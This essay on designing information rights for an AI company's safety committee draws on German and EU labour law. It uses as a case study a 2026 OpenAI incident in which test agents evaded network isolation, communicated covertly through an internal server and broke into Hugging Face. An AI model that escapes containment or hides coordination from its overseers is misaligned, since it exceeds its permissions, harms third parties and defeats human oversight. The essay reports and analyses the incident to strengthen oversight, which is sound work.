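A test in India shows how a company can bypass an approval right. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before use. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the joint board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that an OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee, after a board meeting several hours long at which Altman had not mentioned it. The joint board could not use its approval right because nobody submitted the decision to it.

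Even when a safety review takes place, it can be very short. In 2024 an unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had squeezed the safety review of its GPT-4o model into one week, though a spokesperson denied that it had cut corners. A committee that receives the results at the end of such a week may have only a day or two to respond.

### The committee's own account of its work

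In May 2026, Kolter described the committee's practice in court, in the case that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. "Many other times", it had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said management had not pushed back.

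A drafter can probably learn more from the informal delays than from the two formal ones. If a release has to wait for the committee's review, management has a good reason to provide missing data quickly, because each day the data is late can postpone the release by a day. Most works councils cannot apply such pressure and have to remind the employer or invoke the law.

This is one witness's description of his own committee, although he gave it in court. It does not identify the models, the dates or the reasons for the delays. The committee can also apply this kind of pressure only while management wants something from it. If the company never plans to release a model, the committee has nothing to delay unless its approval right also covers training and testing.

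### The Hugging Face incident

The 2026 incident involved such a model. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. It meant to keep most of them cut off from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. They left each other messages on an internal server, and some eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this.

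The following chronology draws on a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published by OpenAI on 26 August 2026. The right-hand column shows who inside the company knew of the problem, according to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message to other agents | Nobody, as far as the account shows |
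| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace the activity to the hacking test and to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the server | Responders find that somebody has taken control of the server; the leaders in charge do not grasp that agents have been using it to communicate |
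| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the server's software to the supplier | The security team |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | Not stated |
| 8–13 July | Agents regain internet access and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as the account shows |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in; OpenAI contacts it as a worried customer | Nobody has yet made the connection |
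| 19 July | Another monitoring alert | Security staff, who begin an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test | The investigators; executives receive regular reports during the response |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Staff first saw the message board about eight weeks before the public disclosure. One team learned of it in May and a group of responders in June, but the leaders who dealt with the server's failure on 5 July apparently did not know about it. Those leaders had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests restarted two days later. By then OpenAI had told an outside software supplier about one part of the problem, but its own leaders still did not know about another part.

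At OpenAI, much of the news never reached management, whereas in Freeman and Lazear's model management knows the facts and keeps them from employees. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some of the signals should have triggered an earlier response. It is unclear from the public account why the team that saw the message board in May did not alert the leaders, or why the leaders did not take the news in.

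The way OpenAI classified the incident may have affected who was told about it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models had adopted "misaligned" strategies, meaning that they pursued their tasks in ways nobody intended. A report that models were secretly cooperating would probably have gone to different people than a report of a server failure, and perhaps to the committee.

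The published evidence is thinnest for the weeks that matter most here, when some OpenAI staff knew and their leaders did not. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the weeks in question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. For example, the report gives the on-call staff's advice on 27 June but does not explain why they thought the test could continue.

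### When the committee heard

The committee's involvement first became public in OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, which announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that a spokesperson repeated this three days later. The committee therefore presumably knew by 21 July, but OpenAI has not published the date when the committee was told.

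The August documents do not settle the matter. The technical report describes regular updates to executive leadership during the response. It mentions the committee in a closing paragraph, as the body providing independent board-level oversight, and adds that the investigation and repairs went through the company's established safety governance. The blog post does not mention the committee. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether the committee had heard of the earlier containment failures or played any role in the events that led to the break-in.

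Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. When Not For Private Gain wrote, it expected the first report soon. It asked OpenAI to explain in the report how and when the company had informed the committee of safety incidents, and what the committee had done in response. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly by early December 2026. The memorandum only requires the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission, so the company could comply without mentioning the committee.

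Nothing known so far shows that OpenAI broke paragraph 10, which entitled the chair to what the company's board received. If nobody told the directors about the message board in May, the alert in June or the restart in July, the paragraph gave the chair no right to hear of them. In that case, OpenAI could have complied while leaving its safety committee uninformed for eight weeks.

Paragraph 9 is harder to assess. Restarting a hacking test two days after discovering that somebody had taken over an internal server looks like an action relating to safety and security in model development. If the paragraph is read broadly, the committee had a right to approve the restart. The words "consistent with current practice" might support a narrower reading, in which the committee reviews only releases. The unpublished contract may show which reading is right.

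Even a fully informed committee would have had little time to act. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which left enough time for an extraordinary meeting. But the responders found the compromised server on 5 July and the tests resumed on 7 July, which left time for little more than a phone call. The committee might also have accepted the same advice as everyone else, since the staff who knew most about the activity on 27 June thought the test could continue. Earlier notice would have given the committee a chance to disagree, but it is uncertain whether part-time directors would have.

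They may also have had little help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anybody to support its oversight of the company, although the foundation has hired people to make grants. When Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in the Musk trial whether the foundation had staff for safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. His answer doesn't suggest a large staff, but the question was about research, so it doesn't show that he thinks the committee is unimportant.

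The foundation has since gained a second director who does not sit on the company's board, as paragraph 14 requires. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline.

### OpenAI's account and its critics'

OpenAI presents the incident as a failure to recognise something new. Its agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and the leaders in charge did not understand what the early signals meant. The company has called the incident a "warning shot", paused part of its training and extended its monitoring. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

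These changes address the problem within management. The company's new procedure for such incidents covers which teams must respond and who can stop a test or approve its restart. OpenAI's published description of that procedure includes no deadline for telling the committee and no role for it in the decision to restart.

The company's critics think it could have foreseen the break-in. Not For Private Gain points to the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, and asks whether the company was considering only its mission, as paragraph 8 of the memorandum requires. California sued in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The foundation, whose committee was supposed to oversee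 the company, is also a defendant.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports from the same filing that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the lawsuit targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

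Neither side is neutral. A complaint contains allegations that a court has yet to test, and OpenAI wrote its account while regulators were asking questions. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer, who co-signed Not For Private Gain's update, also represents the plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit against OpenAI and other developers. But the two sides largely agree on the dates, most of which come from OpenAI. They disagree about what the company's leaders understood at the time and what they should have understood.

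The remedy depends on who is correct. If OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board, requiring them to inform the committee would have changed nothing in May or June, and only a duty to report that started with the team or the responders could have worked. If the leaders knew enough on 5 July and restarted the tests anyway, the committee needed a right to approve the restart. On the company's own account, both remedies would have been relevant, since staff knew of the message board by late May and leaders knew of a compromised server by 5 July.

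The public does not know how many of the 80 incidents the committee was aware of. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee could have asked for a list at any time, but only if it had known there were incidents to list.

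## Deciding what must be disclosed and who must start

The first drafting choice is whether to give management a duty to report unprompted or the committee a right to ask. German law often puts both in one clause. The most useful models are sections 80 and 106 of the Works Constitution Act, for works councils and economic committees, and section 90 of the Stock Corporation Act, for the supervisory boards of public companies.

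### Three German clauses

Section 80(2) gives the works council a general right to the information and documents it needs from the employer "to discharge its duties", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation. It also settles some likely disputes in advance. For example, the council's representatives may inspect the payroll, and the employer must report on people who work in the plant without a contract with the company, including their tasks and how long they will stay.

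Such a broad clause works because the Act lists the council's duties at length, from checking that the employer follows safety rules to protecting jobs. If a charter says only that a safety committee "oversees safety", management can dispute whether the committee needs a particular document. Anyone drafting a general clause should therefore list the committee's tasks first.

Section 106 takes the opposite approach and lists twelve subjects on which the employer must inform the economic committee. The list begins with "inter alia" and ends with a catch-all for anything else that may materially affect employees' interests. In a takeover, the documents must cover the potential buyer and its plans for the business, even if several bidders are still competing.

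The employer must also explain what this information means for staffing, so committee members don't have to work it out from the accounts. A similar rule could require an AI company to state, with each evaluation result, what the result obliges it to do under its safety framework.

Under section 109, a conciliation committee can settle disputes over missing, late or inadequate information, but only after the economic committee has requested the information. Members who have never heard of a takeover won't request the papers on it, so they cannot easily enforce the reporting duty when they need it most.

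Section 90 gives management a timetable, here in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version:

| Subject of the report | When management owes it |
|---|---|
| Business policy and major plans for finance, investment and staffing | At least once a year, and without undue delay if circumstances change |
| Profitability | At the board meeting on the annual accounts |
| Sales and the state of the business | At least once a quarter |
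| Deals that may significantly affect profit or liquidity | If possible, early enough for the board to give its view first |
| Other important events | When they occur, to the board's chair |
| Any matter concerning the company | Whenever the board or one of its members demands it |

The planning report must include any departures from earlier targets and the reasons for them. This rule would suit a safety committee, because a company that promised in January to finish a safeguard by June and missed that date would have to explain the delay in its next report.

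Reports on important events go to the chair, who must tell the other members by the next meeting. Paragraph 10 of the California memorandum also routes information through the chair but has no such rule. Section 90 covers subsidiaries too, and an important event at an affiliated company counts if the management board knows of it. This condition limits the clause, since management boards usually know about a merger but may not know what a testing team saw last week.

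### When a right to ask fails

A committee can use a right to ask only if it knows roughly what information exists and who has it. In June 2026, OpenAI's committee could have asked whether agents under test were leaving each other messages on an internal server, but nobody would think to ask that without already knowing about the message board. If the committee had asked a broader question, such as whether the tests were under control, leaders might have honestly answered yes, since they apparently didn't know about the message board either.

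To set up a European Works Council (EWC), employees need to show that the company has enough staff in enough countries, but the company holds the figures. At the logistics group Kühne & Nagel, the German works council asked for staff numbers by country, the structure of the group and the names of employee representatives elsewhere. According to Eurofound, the German company, whose parent was outside the EU, accepted that it had to provide this information but said it was unable to. The European Court of Justice ruled that the duty still applied. Eurofound reported that the court ruled on the extent of this duty in another case in July 2004.

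German courts expect supervisory boards to ask for information. In one case, a company that had long been inactive made property deals that violated its articles of association. According to PwC's *Supervision Remains Mandatory*, the Federal Court of Justice rejected the argument that the supervisory board could not act because nobody had informed it. The law firm FGvW says each member has a duty to insist on adequate reports.

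This rule is useful against passive boards, and a safety committee's charter could copy it. But it helps most when the right question is obvious. That board's members could have asked every quarter whether the company had done any business, whereas no equally simple question would have uncovered the message board.

Merchant ships have a better arrangement. On a German ship, an elected ship's committee represents the crew. The Works Constitution Act requires the master to brief the committee fully and regularly on the ship's operations, including safety on board, and to show it the logbooks on request. For some entries, the committee can demand a copy and add its own comments. Everyone on board knows that the log exists, so the committee doesn't have to guess what to ask for.

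An AI company could do the same by sending its safety committee a short register of evaluations, incidents and decisions, with the full documents available on request. The company would then have a duty to report only what is in the register, and the committee would have a right to ask for the rest.

Neither right requires the company to collect information it does not already have. Training is an exception under Section 96 of the Act, which requires the employer to find out what training the staff need if the works council asks. A safety committee needs a similar power to have an evaluation run or repeated.

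### How scope shrinks in practice

Management can lawfully withhold information about matters outside the scope of the right to information. European Works Councils (EWCs) have often had this problem with the word "transnational", because their rights cover only cross-border matters.

Under the 2009 directive, a matter was transnational if it concerned the whole company or establishments in at least two member states. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2024) notes that the preamble also included matters of importance to the European workforce, regardless of how many countries they involved. Each side could therefore cite a passage that supported its position.

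Alcoa, an aluminium producer, planned job cuts in Spain that amounted to over 20% of its European workforce. It informed its European works council (EWC) when it began talks with the Spanish works councils. The EWC thought it should have heard first, while it could still influence the decision, and asked a court in Rotterdam to stop the Spanish talks and reverse their results. According to Littler's *Dutch Court Recognizes Limit on Authority of European Works Councils*, the court first had to decide whether Alcoa had any duty to consult the EWC, which depended on whether cuts in one country were a transnational matter.

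In the 2025 directive, the European Union acknowledged that uncertainty about the term had caused disputes. Measures in one country now count if management can reasonably expect consequences for workers in another. This is an improvement because management can't escape the duty by failing to consider the consequences. But the preamble excludes trivial effects and "ordinary operational decisions", and companies will probably argue about those words. An AI company could describe the restart of a paused test as an ordinary operational decision.

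The decision may also belong to another company in the group. Leuchters and Sick (2020), in *Germany's Council Presidency*, write that foreign parents often make the strategic decisions for their German subsidiaries, which leaves even a codetermined supervisory board with little room to act. In January 2008 Nokia, headquartered in Finland, announced that it would close its plant in Bochum and move production to Hungary and Romania. The closure affected around 2,000 employees, according to Eurofound's *Social plan for redundant workers agreed at Nokia plant in Bochum* (2008). Although this was plainly a cross-border matter, Nokia's EWC and the European Metalworkers' Federation hired two legal experts to examine whether the announcement had broken the EWC directive, according to IndustriALL, a global union federation.

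Head offices normally decide on plant closures, so Nokia may not have been trying to avoid German law when it made the decision in Finland. The effect on the German representatives was much the same as if it had been. German law also gives them limited help in getting information from a parent company, because the courts have not settled whether an employer must obtain it for the works council, according to Hogan Lovells.

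A company can also choose a legal form that keeps employees off the board. A German company may convert into a European company (Societas Europaea, or SE) under EU law. Management and employee representatives negotiate over board seats, and if they fail to agree, the employees keep the share they had before. Leuchters and Sick explain that this share then stays fixed, however much the company grows. If a company converts with 480 employees, just under the threshold of 500, it never has to give employees a seat, even if it later employs 5,000 people. If it converts with 1,900, it can keep the employees' share at one third of the seats instead of raising it to half.

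These two cases differ greatly in access to information. Employees with a third of the seats have fewer votes than they otherwise would, but the shareholder side could outvote them anyway, and each employee member can still demand reports. Employees without seats lose this access and have to rely on the works council and the economic committee.

Avoidance of codetermination is common and growing. Sick (2024), in *Erosion der Unternehmensmitbestimmung*, looked at companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany, which normally have to give employees half the board seats. The share that did so fell from 67.5% in 2019 to 60.5% in 2022. Some of the others use loopholes, but 172 companies ignore the codetermination laws, according to an interview about the study, Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Mitbestimmungsvermeidung und -ignorierung nimmt rapide zu*. Leuchters and Sick name the retailers C&A, Müller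 and H&M among the companies that operate in Germany under a foreign legal form, which exempts them from the German rules on board seats.

These figures come from a union-linked foundation that wants to close the loopholes, and they don't show each company's motive. In a press release on Sick's study, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024) acknowledges that some companies avoid codetermination only as a side effect. But this explanation looks weak for many SEs. In a separate count by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), 68 of 87 SEs with more than 2,000 employees in Germany avoided equal representation. A third of those 68 had a purely domestic focus, and so had little obvious need for a form designed for cross-border business.

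AI companies can more easily narrow an information right, because they write the safety frameworks that define which models and risks count. If a committee's right covers only models above a threshold in the framework, the company can shrink the right by raising the threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The median score was 18%. They found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise when there was no log of changes.

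The right should therefore cover every frontier model that the company, its affiliates or its contractors train, test or use, whatever the framework calls it. It should also bind each company in the group that holds the information. Otherwise the company may tell the committee, as Kühne & Nagel told its works council, that another company in the group has the information and won't supply it.

### Closed lists and general clauses

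A closed list is easy to follow and enforce, because anyone can check whether management sent the monthly report. But drafters cannot list what they haven't thought of. Lawmakers later added environmental policy to section 106 as item 5a and takeovers as item 9a. Another section of the Act now mentions plans to use artificial intelligence.

This weakness is serious for frontier AI. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and their frameworks concentrated on set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under a list based on those categories, OpenAI's committee would have received the scores from the hacking tests but probably would not have learned that the agents were cooperating in secret.

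General clauses cover new risks, but management decides what is "material" or "severe" and can do so without telling anyone. A manager who doesn't want to report a problem can usually find an honest reason to consider it minor. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "material" and "severe" without measurable conditions.

Section 106 combines a list with a catch-all, and most drafters should copy this structure. Takeovers plainly affect employees' interests and so should fall under the catch-all, but listing them by name means that nobody has to argue about it while the bidding is under way.

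Employers object that broad duties create unnecessary paperwork. When Germany was preparing its supply chain law, which also extended the Works Constitution Act, the leasing industry association BDL (2021) asked for less legal uncertainty and bureaucracy. It raised the extension of the Act as a separate concern.

The worry about too much paperwork is reasonable. A company that runs 25 tests three times on each of 40 saved versions of a model has 3,000 results. At ten pages per report, the committee would receive 30,000 pages, and a single important result would be very hard to find. A register with one line per run would fill about 60 pages, and members could sort it to show the runs near a threshold. If the testing software filled in the register, staff would spend little time on it.

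### A model schedule

The draft below combines the list and catch-all of section 106, the regular reports of section 90, and the ship's log. It is untested, and each company would have to adapt the job titles.

| Matter | Document | Owner | Sent or requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Register of every run, including failed, stopped and repeated ones, with date, model version, settings and score | Head of evaluations | Register sent, with full reports for runs near or above a threshold; other reports and raw logs on request |
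| Changes to tests or thresholds | Old and new wording, the reason, who approved the change, and recent results under both versions | Manager of the safety framework | Sent |
| Training decisions | Note on each decision to start, change, pause, resume or scale up a run above a set size, with known risks and rejected options | Head of training | Note sent; technical plans on request |
| Internal deployment | List of unreleased models in use, with their users, permissions and monitoring | Head of internal systems | Sent at first use and whenever permissions widen; usage records on request |
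| Safeguards switched off or loosened | Log with start and end times, reason and approver | Head of security | Sent |
| Incidents and near misses | First entry by the person who noticed the event, then the investigation file and any decision to restart | Head of incident response | First entry and restart decision sent; file on request |
| Reports to outsiders | Copy of any safety or security report to a regulator, supplier or outside evaluator | General counsel | Sent |
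| Anything else that may matter | Quarterly statement that lists other safety concerns or declares that there are none | Chief executive | Sent |

Failed and repeated runs matter because a company can keep testing until it gets a comfortable result. Suppose a model crosses a danger threshold in 70% of runs. A single run then has a 30% chance of looking safe. If the company makes five independent runs and reports only the safest result, the chance that the report looks safe is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A company can have honest reasons to repeat a run, such as a software fault, so the register needs a column for the reason. The committee can judge whether that reason is plausible if it sees all five runs.

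Section 90 makes the management board responsible for reporting. The schedule instead names people closer to the work, because leaders may not know what their staff have seen, as apparently happened at OpenAI. The first entry on an incident should therefore go directly from the register to the committee, without a manager's approval. A manager can add a correction or a calmer assessment afterwards.

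Incidents also need a factual definition. If staff have to report "misaligned behaviour", a team that considers an event a server problem won't report it. "Any activity by a model outside the permissions set for the test" would have covered both the message board at OpenAI and the forbidden internet access. This definition would also produce many trivial entries, such as an agent trying and failing to open a locked folder. The register could group these by type and show how often each occurs.

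The row on reports to outsiders is based on section 89 of the Works Constitution Act, which requires the employer to give the works council a copy of the official notice of a workplace accident. Copying an existing document takes almost no work. Under this row, OpenAI's committee would have received the company's report to its software supplier a day before the hacking tests resumed.

The chief executive's quarterly statement is meant to make silence harder to defend. Without it, management can later claim that it did not think a problem was important enough to mention. A signed declaration that there were no other concerns can turn out to be false, so most executives will ask their staff a few questions before signing.

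Any change to the schedule should require the committee's consent. Otherwise, when results become awkward, management could drop a row, or rename evaluations "experiments" and leave them out of the register. The committee should also agree to delete rows that nobody reads.

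## Fixing the moment at which the committee is told

A company can send its safety committee every document on a list and still send them too late to be useful. Labour laws usually deal with this through the phrase "in good time", which appears in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and in Germany's Works Constitution Act. Neither text gives a number of days, and the phrase is probably the most contested in these laws. In research for the European Commission, 115 of the 126 employee representatives who reported problems with consultation said it came too late.

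The dispute is mainly about whether a company must inform workers before it makes a decision or only before it carries the decision out, weeks or months later. Unions want to hear before the company decides. In 1997 Zygmunt Tyszkiewicz, who led the European employers' federation UNICE, told European Voice, a Brussels newspaper, that companies should consult workers "well before a decision is implemented rather than before it is taken". He called the unions' demand "manifestly impossible" because he thought it would let employees take management decisions in countries where they have no seats on the board. This overstates the demand, since a body that gives its opinion before a decision still doesn't vote on it. The gap between a decision and its implementation can be long, as it was in the case he was discussing.

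### The closure at Vilvoorde

On 27 February 1997 Louis Schweitzer, the head of the French car maker Renault, announced that the company would close its 3,100-worker plant in Vilvoorde, north of Brussels, by July. According to Eurofound's *The Renault-Vilvorde affair* (1997), Renault presented the decision as irrevocable and told the plant's works council ten minutes before the press. It had already informed the French government, the Belgian prime minister and the head of the Flemish government.

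Renault also had a European committee of employee representatives, set up by voluntary agreement. The agreement required one meeting a year, called by the committee's chair, Schweitzer. The committee's secretary asked for an extraordinary meeting about the closure, but nothing in the agreement obliged Schweitzer to call one. He eventually moved the spring meeting to 11 March and used it to defend the closure and repeat that it was final. Four days earlier, workers across Renault's European plants had gone on strike for an hour.

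Renault told the employee side after deciding to close the plant but four months before the closure, so whether it did so "in good time" depends on whether the phrase means before the decision or before the closure. Eurofound's correspondent thought that the ten minutes' notice had formally satisfied the EU directive on collective redundancies. The European Commission disagreed and issued an opinion that Renault had failed to respect both that directive and the one on European Works Councils (EWCs). The Irish Times' *EU reviews worker rights amid row over Renault plant closure* called this step unprecedented.

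The courts also ruled against Renault. On 3 April the Brussels labour tribunal found that the company had ignored its duties to inform and negotiate with the works council, and annulled the closure. Such rulings are extremely rare. A Belgian labour lawyer quoted in Eurofound's *Tribunal decision annuls Renault closure* (1997) could think of only one precedent, a case involving a vinegar factory in the late 1950s. According to European Sources Online, a French appeal court held that Renault had to convene its European committee before closing the plant.

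Renault appealed against the Belgian ruling and meanwhile restarted the procedure it had skipped. "Procedural issues do not change economic realities", its spokesman said. UNICE cited the rulings as proof that the existing directives were strong enough, and they did delay Renault and damage its reputation. But the rulings concerned only the procedure. Once Renault had held the missing meetings, it was free to close the plant as it had announced in February, and it did.

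Earlier consultation might not have saved the plant either, since its labour costs were 30% above those of Renault's French plants. But Renault had considered closing its factory in Slovenia instead, and decided against it because that factory gave it access to the Italian and eastern European markets. While both options were open, the employees' arguments could have affected the choice. By 11 March, Schweitzer could have kept the plant open only by publicly reversing his decision.

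### Tying information to the plan

German law requires employers to inform works councils at the planning stage. Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer must tell the works council in due time of any plans for new premises, technical equipment, working procedures or jobs, and supply the documents. Working procedures expressly include the use of artificial intelligence. The employer must also consult the council early enough that its suggestions and objections "can be taken into account in the plans", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation. Section 90 of the Stock Corporation Act is a separate provision that governs reports to the supervisory board.

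A usable test of "in good time" is whether an objection could still have changed the plan. An employer that tells the works council about a new machine after signing the contract has told it too late, even if the machine will not arrive for six months. Similarly, an AI company that tells its committee about a training run after fixing the design and reserving the chips has left little to discuss.

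One weakness of the test is that somebody must judge afterwards what could still have changed. Being informed also doesn't guarantee influence. *Betriebliche Weiterbildung als Handlungsfeld der Betriebsräte in Zeiten der Transformation* (Erol and Ahlers, 2023) cites a study of works councillors at Deutsche Telekom, in which only 35% felt informed about the company's current staff training strategy and 27% saw a chance to help shape it.

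The Act is stricter about dismissals. A notice of dismissal is void if the employer has not consulted the works council first, so the employer has to send its reasons before it can give notice, and nobody needs to argue about what "in good time" means.

EU law remained vague about timing for longer. The 2009 directive required management to inform a European works council (EWC) early enough for an in-depth assessment, and to consult it early enough for an opinion on "proposed measures". The Commission concluded in 2024 that the directive did not unambiguously require consultation before the decision, although the word "proposed" suggests that the decision is still open. Most EWCs operate under their own agreements with management, and only about 42% of these agreements contained any rules on timing. Management had to give a reasoned reply to an EWC's opinion only if the agreement required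 it or if the EWC was one of about 20 that used the directive's default rules.

The 2025 revision requires management to reply to the EWC's opinion in writing, with reasons, before deciding. This helps because a manager has to read an objection to explain why it is wrong, and because the dated reply shows whether management answered before it decided.

The European Union deliberately did not set a fixed number of days. According to the preamble, a rigid timetable could cause undue delay, and the time allowed should depend on urgency and complexity. If the representatives take unreasonably long, management no longer has to reply to them before it decides.

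The parties can therefore still argue about what is reasonable. The directive also does not define when a company adopts a decision. Managers who have made up their minds can postpone the formal vote, collect the opinion, send a polite reply and then vote as they had planned. Renault could probably have done this within a few weeks.

### How information becomes late

Managers can describe a plan as just an idea until they have settled it. A study cited by the Commission found that managers mostly inform EWCs when the news is "official and certain", usually just before the public announcement or at the same time. Listed companies have good reason to be cautious, because news of a restructuring can move the share price. But a plan becomes certain when management decides on it, so representatives who have to wait for certainty will always hear after the decision.

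A safety committee's charter could require that the committee be told at an earlier and more visible point, such as the first request for chips, money or staff for a training run. Such a request has a date, and a manager who has asked for 10,000 chips cannot easily claim that the project is still only an idea.

Management also informs members too late when it hands out the papers at the meeting. Members then read while somebody presents, and the minutes record that management informed them. Surveys rarely cover this directly. *Contesting the Development of European Works Councils in the Chemicals Sector* (Waddington, 2006) provides the nearest evidence, from a survey of 250 EWC representatives from 39 companies. The questionnaire defined information as useful if it came in a suitable form, usually in writing, and early enough for the representatives to assess it and prepare a response.

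| Subject | Not raised | Raised, but information useless | Useful information, no consultation | Useful information and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closures or cutbacks | 11% | 8% | 41% | 40% |
| Mergers and takeovers | 9% | 7% | 61% | 23% |
| New technology policy | 37% | 12% | 37% | 13% |
| Research and development policy | 36% | 11% | 43% | 11% |

The "useless" column covers both late papers and bad ones, so late papers alone cannot have been the main problem on these subjects. More often, management either never raised the subject or provided decent information but did not consult. Technology and research, the subjects closest to a safety committee's work, had the worst results. The survey is 20 years old and about a third of those contacted replied, but the differences between subjects are large.

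A charter can deal with late papers by counting them as sent only when every member can open the complete version. If management changes the papers significantly, the waiting period should start again. When papers are late, the committee should choose whether to discuss the item anyway or postpone the decision, so that management cannot keep an awkward item off the agenda by delaying its papers.

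A company can also split a decision into steps that are each too small to report. Renault's restructuring in 1997 combined the Belgian closure with the end of two Spanish assembly lines and about 2,800 job cuts in France. If Renault had announced these a few months apart, it could have called each a national matter. The 2025 directive's wider definition of a cross-border matter would make this harder. The wider definition is only indirect evidence that companies split decisions, since the directive's preamble contains no claim that they do so on purpose.

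A decision can be split into small steps without anyone intending it. In early July 2026, OpenAI's staff rebuilt a server, reported a software flaw to the supplier and resumed the hacking tests. Each step could pass for routine technical work. Together they meant the company kept testing models whose agents had just taken over one of its servers, and nobody may ever have considered this as a single decision.

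A reporting threshold makes it easier for a company to avoid reporting a large change by splitting it into smaller ones. If a company must report any extension of a training run by more than 10%, it could extend the run by 9% five times and finish with about 1.54 times the original amount of training (1.09⁵) without reporting anything. The charter should therefore apply the threshold to the total of all changes to the same model since the last report. The Works Constitution Act has a different safeguard for employee transfers. A move to another work area counts as a transfer if it will last more than a month, but a shorter move also counts if it substantially changes the working conditions.

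### Calendar, event and gate

A charter can tie the duty to inform to a calendar, an event or a gate. With a calendar trigger, management reports on fixed dates, such as at a quarterly meeting. With an event trigger, it reports when a specified event occurs, such as a security alert, a test score above a threshold or the disabling of a safeguard. With a gate, management may not take a certain step, such as restarting training or releasing a model, until the committee has had the papers for a set number of days.

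Calendar triggers are easy to follow and don't depend on anyone's judgement, but problems rarely arise just before a meeting. If a company acts on a problem *w* days after staff notice it, and the committee meets every *T* days, the chance that a meeting falls in between is *w*/*T*, provided *w* is less than *T*. About half of European works councils have one full meeting a year. The 2025 revision of the European Works Council Directive raises the default to two and keeps a separate right to timely information in exceptional circumstances, so it combines calendar and event triggers.

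An event trigger can be much faster, but somebody has to recognise the event. A gate works even if nobody has recognised a problem, because management has to produce papers before it can go ahead. The gate gives the committee time to think but no early warning, because the waiting period starts only when management is ready to act.

### Testing the triggers on the OpenAI dates

The dates of the Hugging Face incident allow a rough comparison. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using the message board around 26 May, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

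The table is a counterfactual that assumes each trigger worked when it was supposed to, the committee read what it received, and everything else happened as it actually did, except where the trigger itself changed the date. The meeting dates and the five-day period are invented.

| Trigger | Committee hears | Warning before the tests resume | Warning before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event: staff see the message board | 26 May | 42 days | 46 days |
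| Event: monitoring alert | 27 June | 10 days | 14 days |
| Calendar: quarterly meeting on 30 June | 30 June | 7 days | 11 days |
| Event: company opens a security incident | 5 July | 2 days | 6 days |
| Gate: five days with the papers before tests resume | 7 July | 5 days, as the tests resume on 12 July | Tests still stopped on 11 July |
| Calendar: quarterly meeting on 15 July | 15 July | None | None |
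| Gate: briefing before a release | Never | None | None |

A committee briefed only before a release would not have heard about the model behind most of the activity, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Whether a quarterly meeting falls in time depends on luck. With meetings every 91 days, the chance of one falling in the 42 days between the first sighting and the restart is 42/91, or 46%. For the ten days after the alert, it is 11%. If the committee met every 30 days, at least one meeting would have fallen within the 42 days, with at least 12 days left before the restart. But the committee would have learned of the message board only if it was in the meeting papers.

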